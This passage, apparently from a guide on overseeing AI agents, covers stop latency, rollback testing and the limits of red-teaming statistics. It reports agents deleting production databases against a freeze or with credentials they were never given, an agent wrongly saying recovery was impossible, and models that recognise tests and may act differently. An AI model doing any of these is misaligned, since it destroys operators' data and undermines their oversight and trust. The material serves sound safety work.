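Perez's figures also imply that people often failed to use an available stop. Of the 120 agentic incidents in the data, the system was stopped in 38. No stop was available in 35 of the other 82, so in the remaining 47 somebody could have stopped the system and did not. Perez describes the same problem outside AI. In February 2026, passengers at a station near Boston walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. Airline pilots are supposed to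 abandon a landing if their approach to the runway is unstable, but they do so in only about 3 per cent of such approaches. A faster stop button would not have helped in either situation.

Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted interruption. One was a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer, and the other was the chatbot Grok, which kept inserting political remarks after its operators first tried to correct it.

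One in five is not the rate at which people stop harmful AI in general, because the database contains reported incidents, and a stop that quietly prevented harm is unlikely to produce a report. The two models agreed in about 80 per cent of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements, then re-examined 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen for their difficulty, and changed five. Autonomy, on which the agentic results depend, was among the least reliably coded variables, and the comparison between legal and technical gaps by autonomy was exploratory. The number of legal gaps is high in large part because a rule classed deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem.

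The coding recorded what stopped each system, not how long it took. It gives the retailer no benchmark for its 390 seconds.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and that the system come to a halt in a safe state. This requirement applies "as appropriate and proportionate", according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

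The requirement does not apply yet. It was due to cover the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026. The law firm Cooley explains that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force a week before that date. The amended *Article 113* postpones the part of the Act that contains Article 14. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. A refund agent for a shop probably falls outside both groups.

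Article 14 touches on several stages of override latency but sets no time limit for any of them. Overseers must be able to detect anomalies and to remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output, which affects the decision stage. The stop button concerns delivery. No stated limit rules out a button that takes ten minutes to work, although a regulator could argue that such slow oversight is not effective. Perez notes that the Act doesn't define a safe state either. The Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but these run from two to fifteen days.

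Perez surveyed 40 AI laws, standards and company policies and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only three of those, in the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to systems in operation. Microsoft's 2022 internal standard comes closer to addressing timing, because it requires developers to document how long a rollback or a feature shutoff takes to reach every endpoint. That covers delivery, the shortest stage in the invented drill.

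The retailer therefore has to set its own limit, and it can work backwards from the loss it is willing to bear. If that loss is *A*, the agent takes *r* harmful actions a second and each costs *c*, the override latency must not exceed

*A* / (*rc*).

If the retailer can tolerate a loss of £10,000 and the fleet issues a wrong £200 refund every two seconds, the fleet must be stopped within 100 seconds. Detection alone takes 120 seconds, so even an automatic stop would be too late. The retailer could also cap refunds at the payment gateway at 18 a minute, slightly above the usual 15. The fleet could then pay at most 45 wrong refunds, or £9,000, during the 150 seconds an automatic stop takes.

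A drill would reveal that the cap can stop an alert from working. At 18 refunds a minute, the fleet can pay at most 90 in five minutes, so an alert set at 105 paid refunds over that period would never go off. The alert has to count the refunds that the agent requests, including those that the cap holds back.

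## Testing whether the damage can be undone

In the invented retailer's median drill, the fleet takes 195 wrongful actions before it stops. Suppose 180 are £200 refunds, worth £36,000 in total, and 15 are emails to customers. The retailer now needs a rollback, a word engineers use for two different jobs.

### Two kinds of rollback

A version rollback restores an earlier version of the agent's model, instructions, tools, policy and memory, which changes what the agent does next. A state rollback reverses what the agent has already done to data and the outside world. The retailer needs both if a faulty instruction caused the wrong refunds. Going back to last week's instruction prevents further wrong refunds, but 180 customers still have the money. If staff recover the money but restart the faulty version, it will pay out again.

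*Revisable by Design* (2026) explains why reversing an agent's actions is harder than restoring its context. The context is data, so the harness can always cut it back to an earlier point, but whether a change to the world can be reversed depends on the action. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems that save checkpoints, which are copies of an agent's state that can be restored later. Some save only the conversation and task progress, others save the files the agent works on, and a third group saves a whole virtual machine, including its running programs. None of these copies includes a payment provider's ledger or a customer's inbox.

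A faithful restore can therefore produce a combination of data that never existed. In one example from Wu and colleagues, an agent removes malware from some software, scans the result and records a pass. If a restore brings back the old files but keeps the record, the agent may release the infected software as safe. The invented retailer would have a similar problem if it restored its order database to the hour before the incident. The database would no longer show the 180 refunds the retailer had already paid, and the agent could pay the same customers again.

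Few researchers have built ways to undo what an agent has done. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27. That count includes systems that only correct a stored fact or back out of a half-finished task. Reversing an outside effect, such as a payment, is rarer. Yet companies do need to reverse agents' actions. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 79 per cent of enterprise respondents had reversed something an agent did.

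### Sorting actions before the agent takes them

Whether staff can undo an action should affect how freely the agent may take it.

| Class | Meaning | Invented example | Control beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Staff can restore the earlier state | A note on an order, or a refund that the provider can still cancel | The harness saves the earlier state |
| Compensable | A further action makes up for the harm, at a cost the retailer has accepted | A settled refund | An employee approves amounts above a limit |
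| Irreversible | No further action makes up for it | An email containing another customer's address | An employee approves it, or the harness delays it |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the actor must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. The last condition is so strict that even a pending refund fails it if the customer has noticed it in a banking app. For money, the retailer can use the looser test of whether a cancellation leaves every balance as it was.

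An action's class can also change over time. A refund, for example, moves from the first row to the second when it settles. The retailer should therefore classify each action by the state it will be in by the time staff try to undo it.

Sorting tools takes a good deal of judgement. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools on a five-step scale. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI system's help, his ratings matched the draft for 75 of 148 tools and were stricter for 67. Some of the disagreement was about whether an incidental notification counts as an outsider seeing the change. An unlabelled tool goes into the strictest class, which is a sensible default for the retailer too.

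Sorting also doesn't necessarily reduce the number of approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs to see when their system would have asked a person for approval. It would have asked before the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action, while a rule that asked before every change would have done so in 18. Their system covered the other 11 because it treated a web request as a possible way for data to leave. In 1,209 harmless runs, their system would have asked 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times. No one was approving actions during the replay, so it doesn't show how often a person would have refused.

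Staff could not realistically approve every email the invented fleet sends. If half of its 43,200 daily actions are emails, they would have 21,600 to read. Delaying the emails would take less staff time. If the harness holds each email for ten minutes, and the stop freezes the mail queue, all 15 wrongful emails would still be waiting when the fleet stops after 390 seconds. A ten-minute hold would have been long enough in eight of the retailer's eleven stop drills.

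### The test procedure

The retailer can test a rollback on the isolated copy in six steps.

1. Testers record a known state. They export the orders, payments, outgoing mail and agent memory for the test accounts, and note the version of the model, instructions, tools and policy. They keep this record where neither the agent nor the restore can change it.
2. The agent makes marked changes. Testers send claims that lead it to edit 50 order notes, pay 20 refunds of £1 and send 10 emails to the retailer's own addresses, each with a reference number.
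3. People make legitimate changes afterwards. An employee corrects the delivery address on one of the affected orders, and a test customer places a new one.
4. The staff who would be on duty in a real incident carry out the rollback from the written instructions, with the agent stopped.
5. Testers compare every record with the export. The only differences should be the legitimate changes and the effects that the retailer had already classed as compensable or irreversible.
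6. Testers restart the restored version, send it one of the original claims and check that it doesn't repeat the harm.

Undoing an agent's changes can also erase work that other people did afterward. Waghmare and Sufi tried three recovery methods on files that an agent had edited. When another person had changed the file after the agent, restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased that person's work. Merging the versions kept both sets of edits when they were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that somebody had added later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that only compared it with its starting state would have passed despite the lost row.

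Before the test, the team should set acceptable values for three measures of the result. *Time to recover* runs from the stop until the last comparison passes. *Data lost* is the number of legitimate changes that the rollback erased or the backup never contained. *Effects left over* are the wrongful changes that remain, in full or in part.

### Undoing the 195 actions

The retailer sorts its 195 wrongful actions by what staff can still do about them.

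| Wrongful actions | What staff do | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| 150 unsettled refunds | Cancel them through the payment provider | £30,000 stays with the retailer, after 20 minutes' work |
| 30 settled refunds | Ask the customers to return the money | 21 customers repay £4,200 within 30 days, and the retailer loses £1,800 |
| 15 emails | Send corrections | All 15 emails remain in customers' inboxes |

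The retailer reversed 77 per cent of the actions and kept or recovered 95 per cent of the money. Neither figure measures the harm from the emails. If one of them gave a customer's address to a stranger, that could be the worst harm of the day.

The 20-minute estimate is based on staff cancelling refunds in bulk. One employee cancelling them by hand, at two minutes each, would need five hours. If the provider settles its refunds four hours after the stop, the employee will have cancelled 120, and the other 30 will settle, doubling the number of settled refunds to 60.

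Restoring the whole order database would be worse than reversing the changes one by one. With a 12-hour-old backup, the retailer would lose the records of about 21,600 other actions to remove 195.

### Three deleted databases

The best-documented recoveries followed deletions by coding agents. In the Replit case already mentioned, an agent deleted the production database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, a community for software businesses, in July 2025. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, and Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes in eleven warnings written in capitals. The agent's replies stated that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, as Fortune (2025) also reports.

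A drill must therefore include an actual restore, because an agent may describe the recovery options wrongly. According to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback also discarded database changes made after the checkpoint, so even a successful restore could have lost later work. Replit has since separated development databases from production ones. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers can now restore a production database to a chosen moment. One plan keeps seven days of history, so customers on it cannot undo a fault this way if they notice it later than that.

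The second case is from February 2026. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted the system behind his course platform, DataTalks.Club. He was using Terraform, which builds and removes cloud infrastructure based on a file listing what exists. His new laptop lacked that file, so Terraform built duplicates. While cleaning these up, the agent unpacked an archive containing the old file and ran a command that destroyed everything listed in it, including two and a half years of students' work. Fortune (2026) also traces the deletion to the set-up of the new laptop.

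The automated backups disappeared with the database. AWS found a copy that Grigorev could not see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He then counted 1,943,200 rows in one table, but he gives no earlier count to compare this with. His nightly backup ran at 2 a.m. and the deletion happened at about 11 p.m., so if AWS restored that day's backup, it lacked up to 21 hours of submissions. Grigorev now keeps separate backups outside Terraform's control. Every night, a program builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it. This shows that the backup can be restored and queried, but not that its data is correct.

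In April 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and began rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were still paying through the payment company Stripe but were missing from the restored database. The invented retailer would create the same kind of mismatch if it restored only its orders.

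Railway later recovered all of the customer's data, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery. Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters, but the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in the dashboard, but the agent used the API, which deleted data immediately. Eleven days earlier, in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee had told another customer about this difference. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and the backups.

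In both 2026 cases, the customer depended on a copy that only the provider could reach. A restore drill would have exposed this beforehand. The drill has to delete the test data by the route an agent would use, because the route a person uses may be better protected.

### How rollbacks fail

| Failure | Invented example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can delete the backups | Its credential also covers backup storage | Try to delete a marked backup with that credential |
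| The old model has gone | The supplier has withdrawn the model that the last good version used | Start the old version from scratch and run its tests |
| Old code meets new data | The new version stores prices in pence, so the old one reads £40 as £4,000 | Run the old version on a copy of today's records |
| The backup contains poisoned memory | A planted note tells the agent that damaged goods need no order check | Plant a harmless marked note, back up, restore and look for it |
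| A retry repeats the harm | The restored agent has no record of a refund it paid | Restore to just before a payment and count the payments |

If the old model is no longer available, the retailer can combine the old instructions with a newer model, but nobody has tested that combination. Until someone does, the only safe earlier setup to return to may be having staff answer the emails themselves.

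Poisoned memory makes it harder to choose a backup. Suppose an attacker plants a note in the agent's memory on Monday and the wrong refunds begin on Thursday. Wednesday's backup looks clean because no money had gone missing, but it contains the note. Replit stores the agent's memory and the database contents in the same checkpoint, which is convenient after an ordinary mistake, but restoring the data can also restore the note. The retailer should be able to restore the two separately and remove any memory entry that came from the attacker's email.

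*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the repeated harm by letting an agent make a simulated bank transfer, then restoring the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. After each restore, the model generated a new reference number, so the bank treated the second request as new. The retailer's idempotency keys, which stay the same across sessions, would prevent this as long as the payment service still has the old key on file.

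Restoring an agent can also let it reuse an approval. In two further trials, a service accepted a single-use approval a second time after a restore, because it checked only whether the approval was genuine. A service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every attempt at reuse. For the invented £600 refund, the gateway should keep such a list where rolling back the agent does not change it.

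### Research on undo for agents

Most designs for undoing an agent's actions borrow from databases, where a transaction either completes in full or has no effect. *POLAR* (2026) summarises two of them. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these in reverse order after a failure. In STRATUS, an undo agent reverses a stack of completed actions, starting with the most recent. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's context and environment together but keeps a memory of the failed attempt, so that the agent may avoid repeating the mistake.

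None of these can recall an email. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) instead holds irreversible actions back until the rest of the job has succeeded. On simulated retail tasks with a 30 per cent chance of a fault at each tool call, far above any normal rate, it completed 17 of 30 (57 per cent) without leaving duplicates or other residue. Six of the alternatives managed at most 7 per cent, but replaying from a checkpoint did about as well as Atomix, with 16 of 30. In a separate test of irreversible sends, Atomix released all 500 valid ones and none of 500 invalid ones. That result depends on someone having classified each tool correctly, which Sufi's review suggests is the difficult part.

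*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each task twice under the same settings, once normally and once with the confirmation of a completed action lost. Two small open models finished 83.5 per cent of the 2,880 normal runs. Where the normal run had succeeded, the disturbed one succeeded only 46.7 per cent of the time. Larger commercial models showed the same kind of gap. An agent that did well in the retailer's ordinary tests could therefore still recover badly.

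Simply retrying duplicated an action in 53.3 per cent of trials. A log kept on the agent's side barely helped, because it could not show whether the other service had carried out the action. Idempotency keys reduced the rate only to 45.4 per cent, because just three of the twelve tasks used services that supported them. In those three tasks, every capable run recovered and none duplicated an action. Before the retailer relies on its keys, testers should send the payment provider the same £1 refund request twice with the same key and check that only one payment appears.

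## What the results can and cannot establish

A successful attack proves that a particular failure can happen. When hidden text in a PDF got the invented refund agent to pay a stranger, one entry in the payment records proved it without any statistics. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of red-teaming as an "existence proof", which produces examples of bad behaviour without measuring how common it is.

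Repeating a known attack after a fix shows just as definitely whether that attack still works. Similarly, if staff in a restore drill rebuild the test database from last night's backup, the recovery path worked for that backup, that amount of data and those staff.

The retailer also wants to forecast how often the agent will pay a wrong refund next month, including under attacks that nobody has written yet. The forecast requires several assumptions, some of them weak.

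### How much 300 trials can show

Before the developers moved the refund limit to the payment gateway, 6 of the team's 300 attack emails led to a wrong refund. The observed rate is 2 per cent, but another 300 emails might have produced three successes or ten. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, using a method that captures it in about 95 of every 100 such tests. One standard method, Wilson's, puts the ends of the range at

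(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *n* is the number of trials, *p* is the observed rate and *z* is 1.96. For 6 successes in 300, the range is 0.9 to 4.3 per cent, so the true rate could plausibly be twice the observed one.

After the change, none of the 300 emails led to a wrong refund. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 300 trials without a wrong refund is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent. The team can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent. For any run of *n* trials without a failure, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.

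Even a 1 per cent attack success rate is dangerous when an attacker can send emails automatically. If each attempt succeeds independently with that probability, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

The 300 emails also contained only 30 different attacks, each sent ten times, so the clean run is less reassuring if the team counts attacks rather than emails.

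| What the team counts in the clean run | Failures | 95 per cent upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that led to a wrong refund | 0 of 300 | 1.0% |
| Versions that led to one in ten tries | 0 of 30 | 9.5% |
| Wrong requests that the gateway paid | 0 of 15 | 18% |

Attackers will write their own versions, and these results don't rule out nearly one in ten of them working. There is even less evidence about the gateway, which was tested only the 15 times the model requested a wrong refund. Testers can get far more evidence by sending wrong requests directly to the gateway.

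These limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the sample. Testing an agent with text hidden in PDFs does not measure how it handles instructions in a photograph. Testing another 10,000 PDFs would narrow the interval, but the result would still not apply to photographs.

### Why miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose the retailer adds a second input filter, and each filter misses 10 per cent of attacks. If the filters' mistakes are independent, the two rates can be multiplied, and only 1 per cent of attacks will get past both. But if both filters miss the same attacks, 10 per cent will still get through. The correct calculation multiplies the first filter's miss rate by the second filter's miss rate on the attacks that the first missed.

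Mistakes tend to coincide, for reasons that *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains for conventional software. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write the same program, hoping that the versions will fail on different inputs. In the experiments the paper cites, this improved reliability, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently. Different teams made similar errors. Some inputs are also harder for any program, so when one version fails, the input is probably difficult and the other version is more likely to fail too.

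The same reasoning applies to the retailer's filters. Suppose 80 per cent of attacks are plain and each filter misses 2.5 per cent of them, while the other 20 per cent are obscure and each filter misses 40 per cent of those. Each filter still misses 10 per cent overall. Even if the filters' mistakes are independent within each group, together they miss

0.8 × 0.025² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 3.25 per cent,

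more than three times the figure from multiplication. An attacker who sends only obscure attacks gets 16 per cent of them past both filters.

Two filters built on language models may be more alike than this, for instance if they were trained on the same public collections of attacks. The retailer can measure the overlap by sending the second filter every attack the first one missed. If the first misses 30 of 300 attacks and the second misses 10 of those 30, the pair misses 3.3 per cent of the 300. The second filter then misses 33 per cent of these harder attacks rather than 10 per cent.

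Adding a different kind of control usually helps more than adding a second filter. For example, wording that gets past both filters doesn't affect the gateway's checks. But different kinds of controls may still share a dependency. In the invented double-refund experiment, the agent and the gateway relied on the same misleading order lookup. Littlewood and Strigini recommend making safety monitors as independent as possible of the system they watch.

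### Attackers and systems change

A confidence interval describes the chance variation in a sample. It applies to future attacks only if they resemble the ones tested, and attackers have good reason to try different ones. In CAISI's experiments, new attacks raised the success rate against one model from 11 to 81 per cent. A larger sample of the old attacks would have made the 11 per cent estimate more precise without revealing the higher rate.

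Testers vary the wording of attacks partly to find out how easily a defence breaks. The OWASP AI Exchange says this result should have only a limited effect on the estimated risk, because it mainly measures how much effort an attacker needs. A defence that resists small changes in wording will stop people who are just playing around. For attacks with severe consequences, the Exchange expects a system to also withstand deliberate effort.

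The system changes too. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, which could be worse than the old one by any amount. The retailer therefore can't simply add up clean results from successive versions. If it sends 300 attacks after each monthly update, it will have 3,600 clean trials after a year, but only 300 on the current version.

A good record is still some evidence that the next release will be sound. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has worked *n* times out of *n*. For an observer with no other information, the chance that it works next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the retailer's last 12 releases were all sound, the chance that the next one is sound is 13/14, or 93 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably too optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones in some important way.

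### Failures too rare to test for

Littlewood and Strigini were mainly interested in systems that must almost never fail, such as flight controls. Suppose a program has run for time *t*₀ without a failure, and the observer had no earlier information about its failure rate. The probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is then

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

The observer can give the program only an even chance of lasting as long again. The same reasoning applies to the invented agent, with emails in place of hours. After 300 attack emails without a failure, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of handling the next 300 without one, and a 10 per cent chance of handling the next 2,700 without one.

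Critical equipment in civil aircraft had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer with no prior information would need to see a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years, to have even odds that the next billion would also be free of failure.

The retailer needs less evidence, but still more than it can realistically collect. If half of the fleet's actions are refunds, it issues about 7.9 million refunds a year. To be 95 per cent confident that it sends fewer than one refund a year to the wrong person, on average, it would need about 24 million trials without such an error. That is three years of live refunds, with no change to the system.

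Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini show this with test data from a command-and-control system. As total testing time grew from 6,380 to 74,364 units, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units, so nearly twelve times the testing made the program less than four times as reliable. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures early, and the rest take much longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running time.

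Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that faster computers let engineers simulate very long tests, but the main doubt then becomes whether the test environment and the program that judges the results are trustworthy. A million emails to a copy of the refund agent would reveal little about a fault that exists only in the real payment system. They add that the limit on what testing can prove depends on the system, the available evidence and how much confidence the decision requires, correcting readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit.

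### Models that recognise a test

The arithmetic so far assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in production. That may be wrong if the model can tell the two apart, an ability known as evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it.

There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from a collection of 413 test runs and 333 real interactions, and asked whether each was a test. A model's score was how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored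 higher than its older ones.

Models often don't mention that they recognise a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that a simple statistical probe of the internals of six open models could separate test prompts from real ones in all six. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's written outputs contained no sign of awareness. Searching the invented agent's reasoning for phrases such as "this looks like a test" could therefore miss most cases. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found such statements extremely rare, but considers it likely that models are sometimes aware without revealing it.

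Other models often mention being tested. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the rate of such statements by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent over its training. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

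It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments with different results. Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal signals of being tested and found that safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change depended on the model. Schoen and colleagues changed how often a model took covert actions by adding or removing reasoning about tests. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to open reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. A model that is good at recognising tests may therefore behave no differently during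 them.

Li and colleagues note that a model might behave better because someone is testing it, or worse because actions in a simulation have no real consequences. The 2026 break-ins during Anthropic's hacking evaluations, where the prompt described the targets as simulated, are a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

The retailer can work out how much this could matter. Suppose the agent recognises a share *r* of the test emails and always behaves correctly when it does. If its true failure rate is *q*, the test will measure

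(1 − *r*)*q*.

If *r* is 90 per cent, only about 30 of the 300 clean emails were informative, and the upper limit rises from 1 to about 10 per cent. That value of *r* is pessimistic, given the mixed evidence on behaviour, but the 300 results do not rule it out.

Testers can check whether a model recognises their emails as tests by mixing them with real ones and asking it which are tests. Li and colleagues have released software for this. They warn that questions that work well on one model can do little better than guessing on another, so a low score may only mean that the questions were poor. Which model wrote the real transcripts also accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in scores, so the retailer should use real transcripts from the model it is testing.

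Attacking the live agent from one of the retailer's own accounts removes any clues that a test environment would give, because the agent uses its real instructions, tools and payment system. The attack email is still artificial, though, and could reveal the test. Real customers' emails don't have this weakness, so checking how the agent handled them is the best way to measure its ordinary mistakes. But those emails include only the attacks that happened to arrive, and the results still apply only to the agent's current version.

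Whether the agent recognizes a test matters less for controls written in ordinary code. The gateway runs the same comparison on a test request as on a real one, unless a developer has written an exception for test accounts, which testers should check for.

### When attack success rates are comparable

Buyers use published attack success rates to choose between models, and security teams use their own to show that a fix worked. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many such comparisons are unsound. They say a fair comparison requires both rates to estimate quantities worth comparing and both tests to measure those quantities accurately.

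The first condition failed in a published comparison of two jailbreaks on Meta's Llama 2. Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89 per cent and GCG had 31 per cent. The gap shows little about which attack is better, because Generation Exploitation generated 392 responses to each harmful request and kept the most promising, while GCG generated one. If each response has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 independent responses will be harmful 98 per cent of the time.

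Sending a plain harmful request many times can work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent such requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with a setting that made its answers more random. They judged at least one response harmful for 83 per cent of the requests. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreaks had a success rate of 88 per cent on the same model. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges.

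The second condition often fails because of errors in judging. Suppose the true success rate is α. If a judge correctly flags a share *T* of the successes and wrongly flags a share *F* of the failures, the measured rate will on average be

*T*α + *F*(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time. A judge that is 80 per cent accurate on both can still report a failure rate of 46 per cent for one and 60 per cent for the other if it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

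False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. If the invented agent's replies mislead customers 0.2 per cent of the time, and an automated judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good replies, the retailer will measure a failure rate of about 1.2 per cent, and most of those failures will be the judge's errors. For refunds, the retailer avoids most of these errors by checking the payment records, but it has no equivalent record for misleading replies.

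The test items can also be flawed. Chu and colleagues' set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how adult websites' paid subscriptions work, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable policy. If the retailer's testers counted refunds as failures even when the policy allows them, a well-behaved agent would look unsafe.

By these standards, the retailer's comparison before and after it moved the refund limit is sound for known attacks, because the team used the same 300 emails, number of tries and payment records both times. But the team wrote those emails before moving the limit, so the comparison doesn't show how the two designs would fare against attacks written for each.

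Developers' published figures are harder to compare because they count attempts in different ways. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often define attack success rate ambiguously, and that correcting this afterwards is usually impossible without detailed logs of each attempt.

### The dispute over red-teaming's value

These weaknesses have led some critics to doubt the practice itself. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six early AI red-teaming exercises and a large body of research. It found no agreement on what red-teaming covered, how to run an exercise or how to judge its success. Testers with little time tended to repeat attacks that were easy to carry out, which left harder risks untested. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of specific harmful behaviour.

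Feffer and colleagues concluded that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk "verge[s] on security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. They accepted that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private. They objected mainly to its role in public debate, where they thought it did more to calm regulators than to solve a problem.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that testers concentrate on the model and neglect the system around it, including the people who use it and the decisions that led to its design. They also call an exercise merely performative unless someone tracks the findings, fixes the faults and checks that the fixes cause no new ones. The invented retailer's work on its gateway would meet this standard, but Majumdar and colleagues would also want someone to have asked, before development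 began, whether the refunds desk needed an agent at all.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by Microsoft's red team, acknowledges scepticism about red-teaming but argues that attacking complete products goes beyond what model safety benchmarks can measure. A person attacking a product can find harms that nobody had thought to include in a benchmark. The team describes repeated rounds of attack and repair that reduce risk but do not eliminate it.

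Feffer and colleagues cite a survey by Schuett and colleagues of staff at leading AI laboratories and other experts, in which 98 per cent supported having outside red teams test powerful models before deployment. That support does not show that such testing works.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because critics mostly object to treating red-teaming as proof of safety, while practitioners mostly defend it as a way to find faults. There is strong evidence that it finds faults, including CAISI's new attacks, but much weaker evidence that it prevents harm overall. Comparing incident rates at companies that do and don't use it would help, but careful companies probably differ from others in many ways besides red-teaming, and few companies publish their incidents.

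### Evidence from outside the tests

Since testing cannot show that a complex system almost never fails, Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing its surroundings to tolerate more frequent failures. In 1993, guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not allow engineers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed better protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

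For the invented retailer, this means limits in the payment gateway, such as a cap on total refunds per hour. The retailer then knows the most it can lose in refunds each hour, even without knowing how often an attack will succeed. Littlewood and Strigini also advise putting critical functions in separate, simple parts, which are easier to analyse. A colleague can check the gateway's refund rules by reading them all in an afternoon, but can't check a language model that way.

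If the gateway's code is simple, its developers may also be able to prove mathematically that it has a stated property, such as never refunding more than the price of an order. The proof would cover every possible request, including ones no tester thought of. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that proofs can contain mistakes, and that they apply to a description of the system and its surroundings, not to the real thing. In the double-refund experiment, a proof that assumed the order data was up to date would have been valid, and the gateway would still have refunded 188 kettles twice. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in 2011 and noted that the tools had improved, but that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

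Incident records can reveal failures that neither testers nor designers imagined. Public databases are a poor guide to how often failures occur, though, and OWASP believes they undercount prompt injection. The retailer's records are more relevant but also biased, because customers will complain about receiving too little but usually not about receiving too much.

A random audit corrects for that bias. If staff check 300 of the week's refunds by hand and find none wrong, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent were wrong. At 21,600 refunds a day, as many as 216 a day could still be wrong, so the audit can catch common mistakes but not rare ones.

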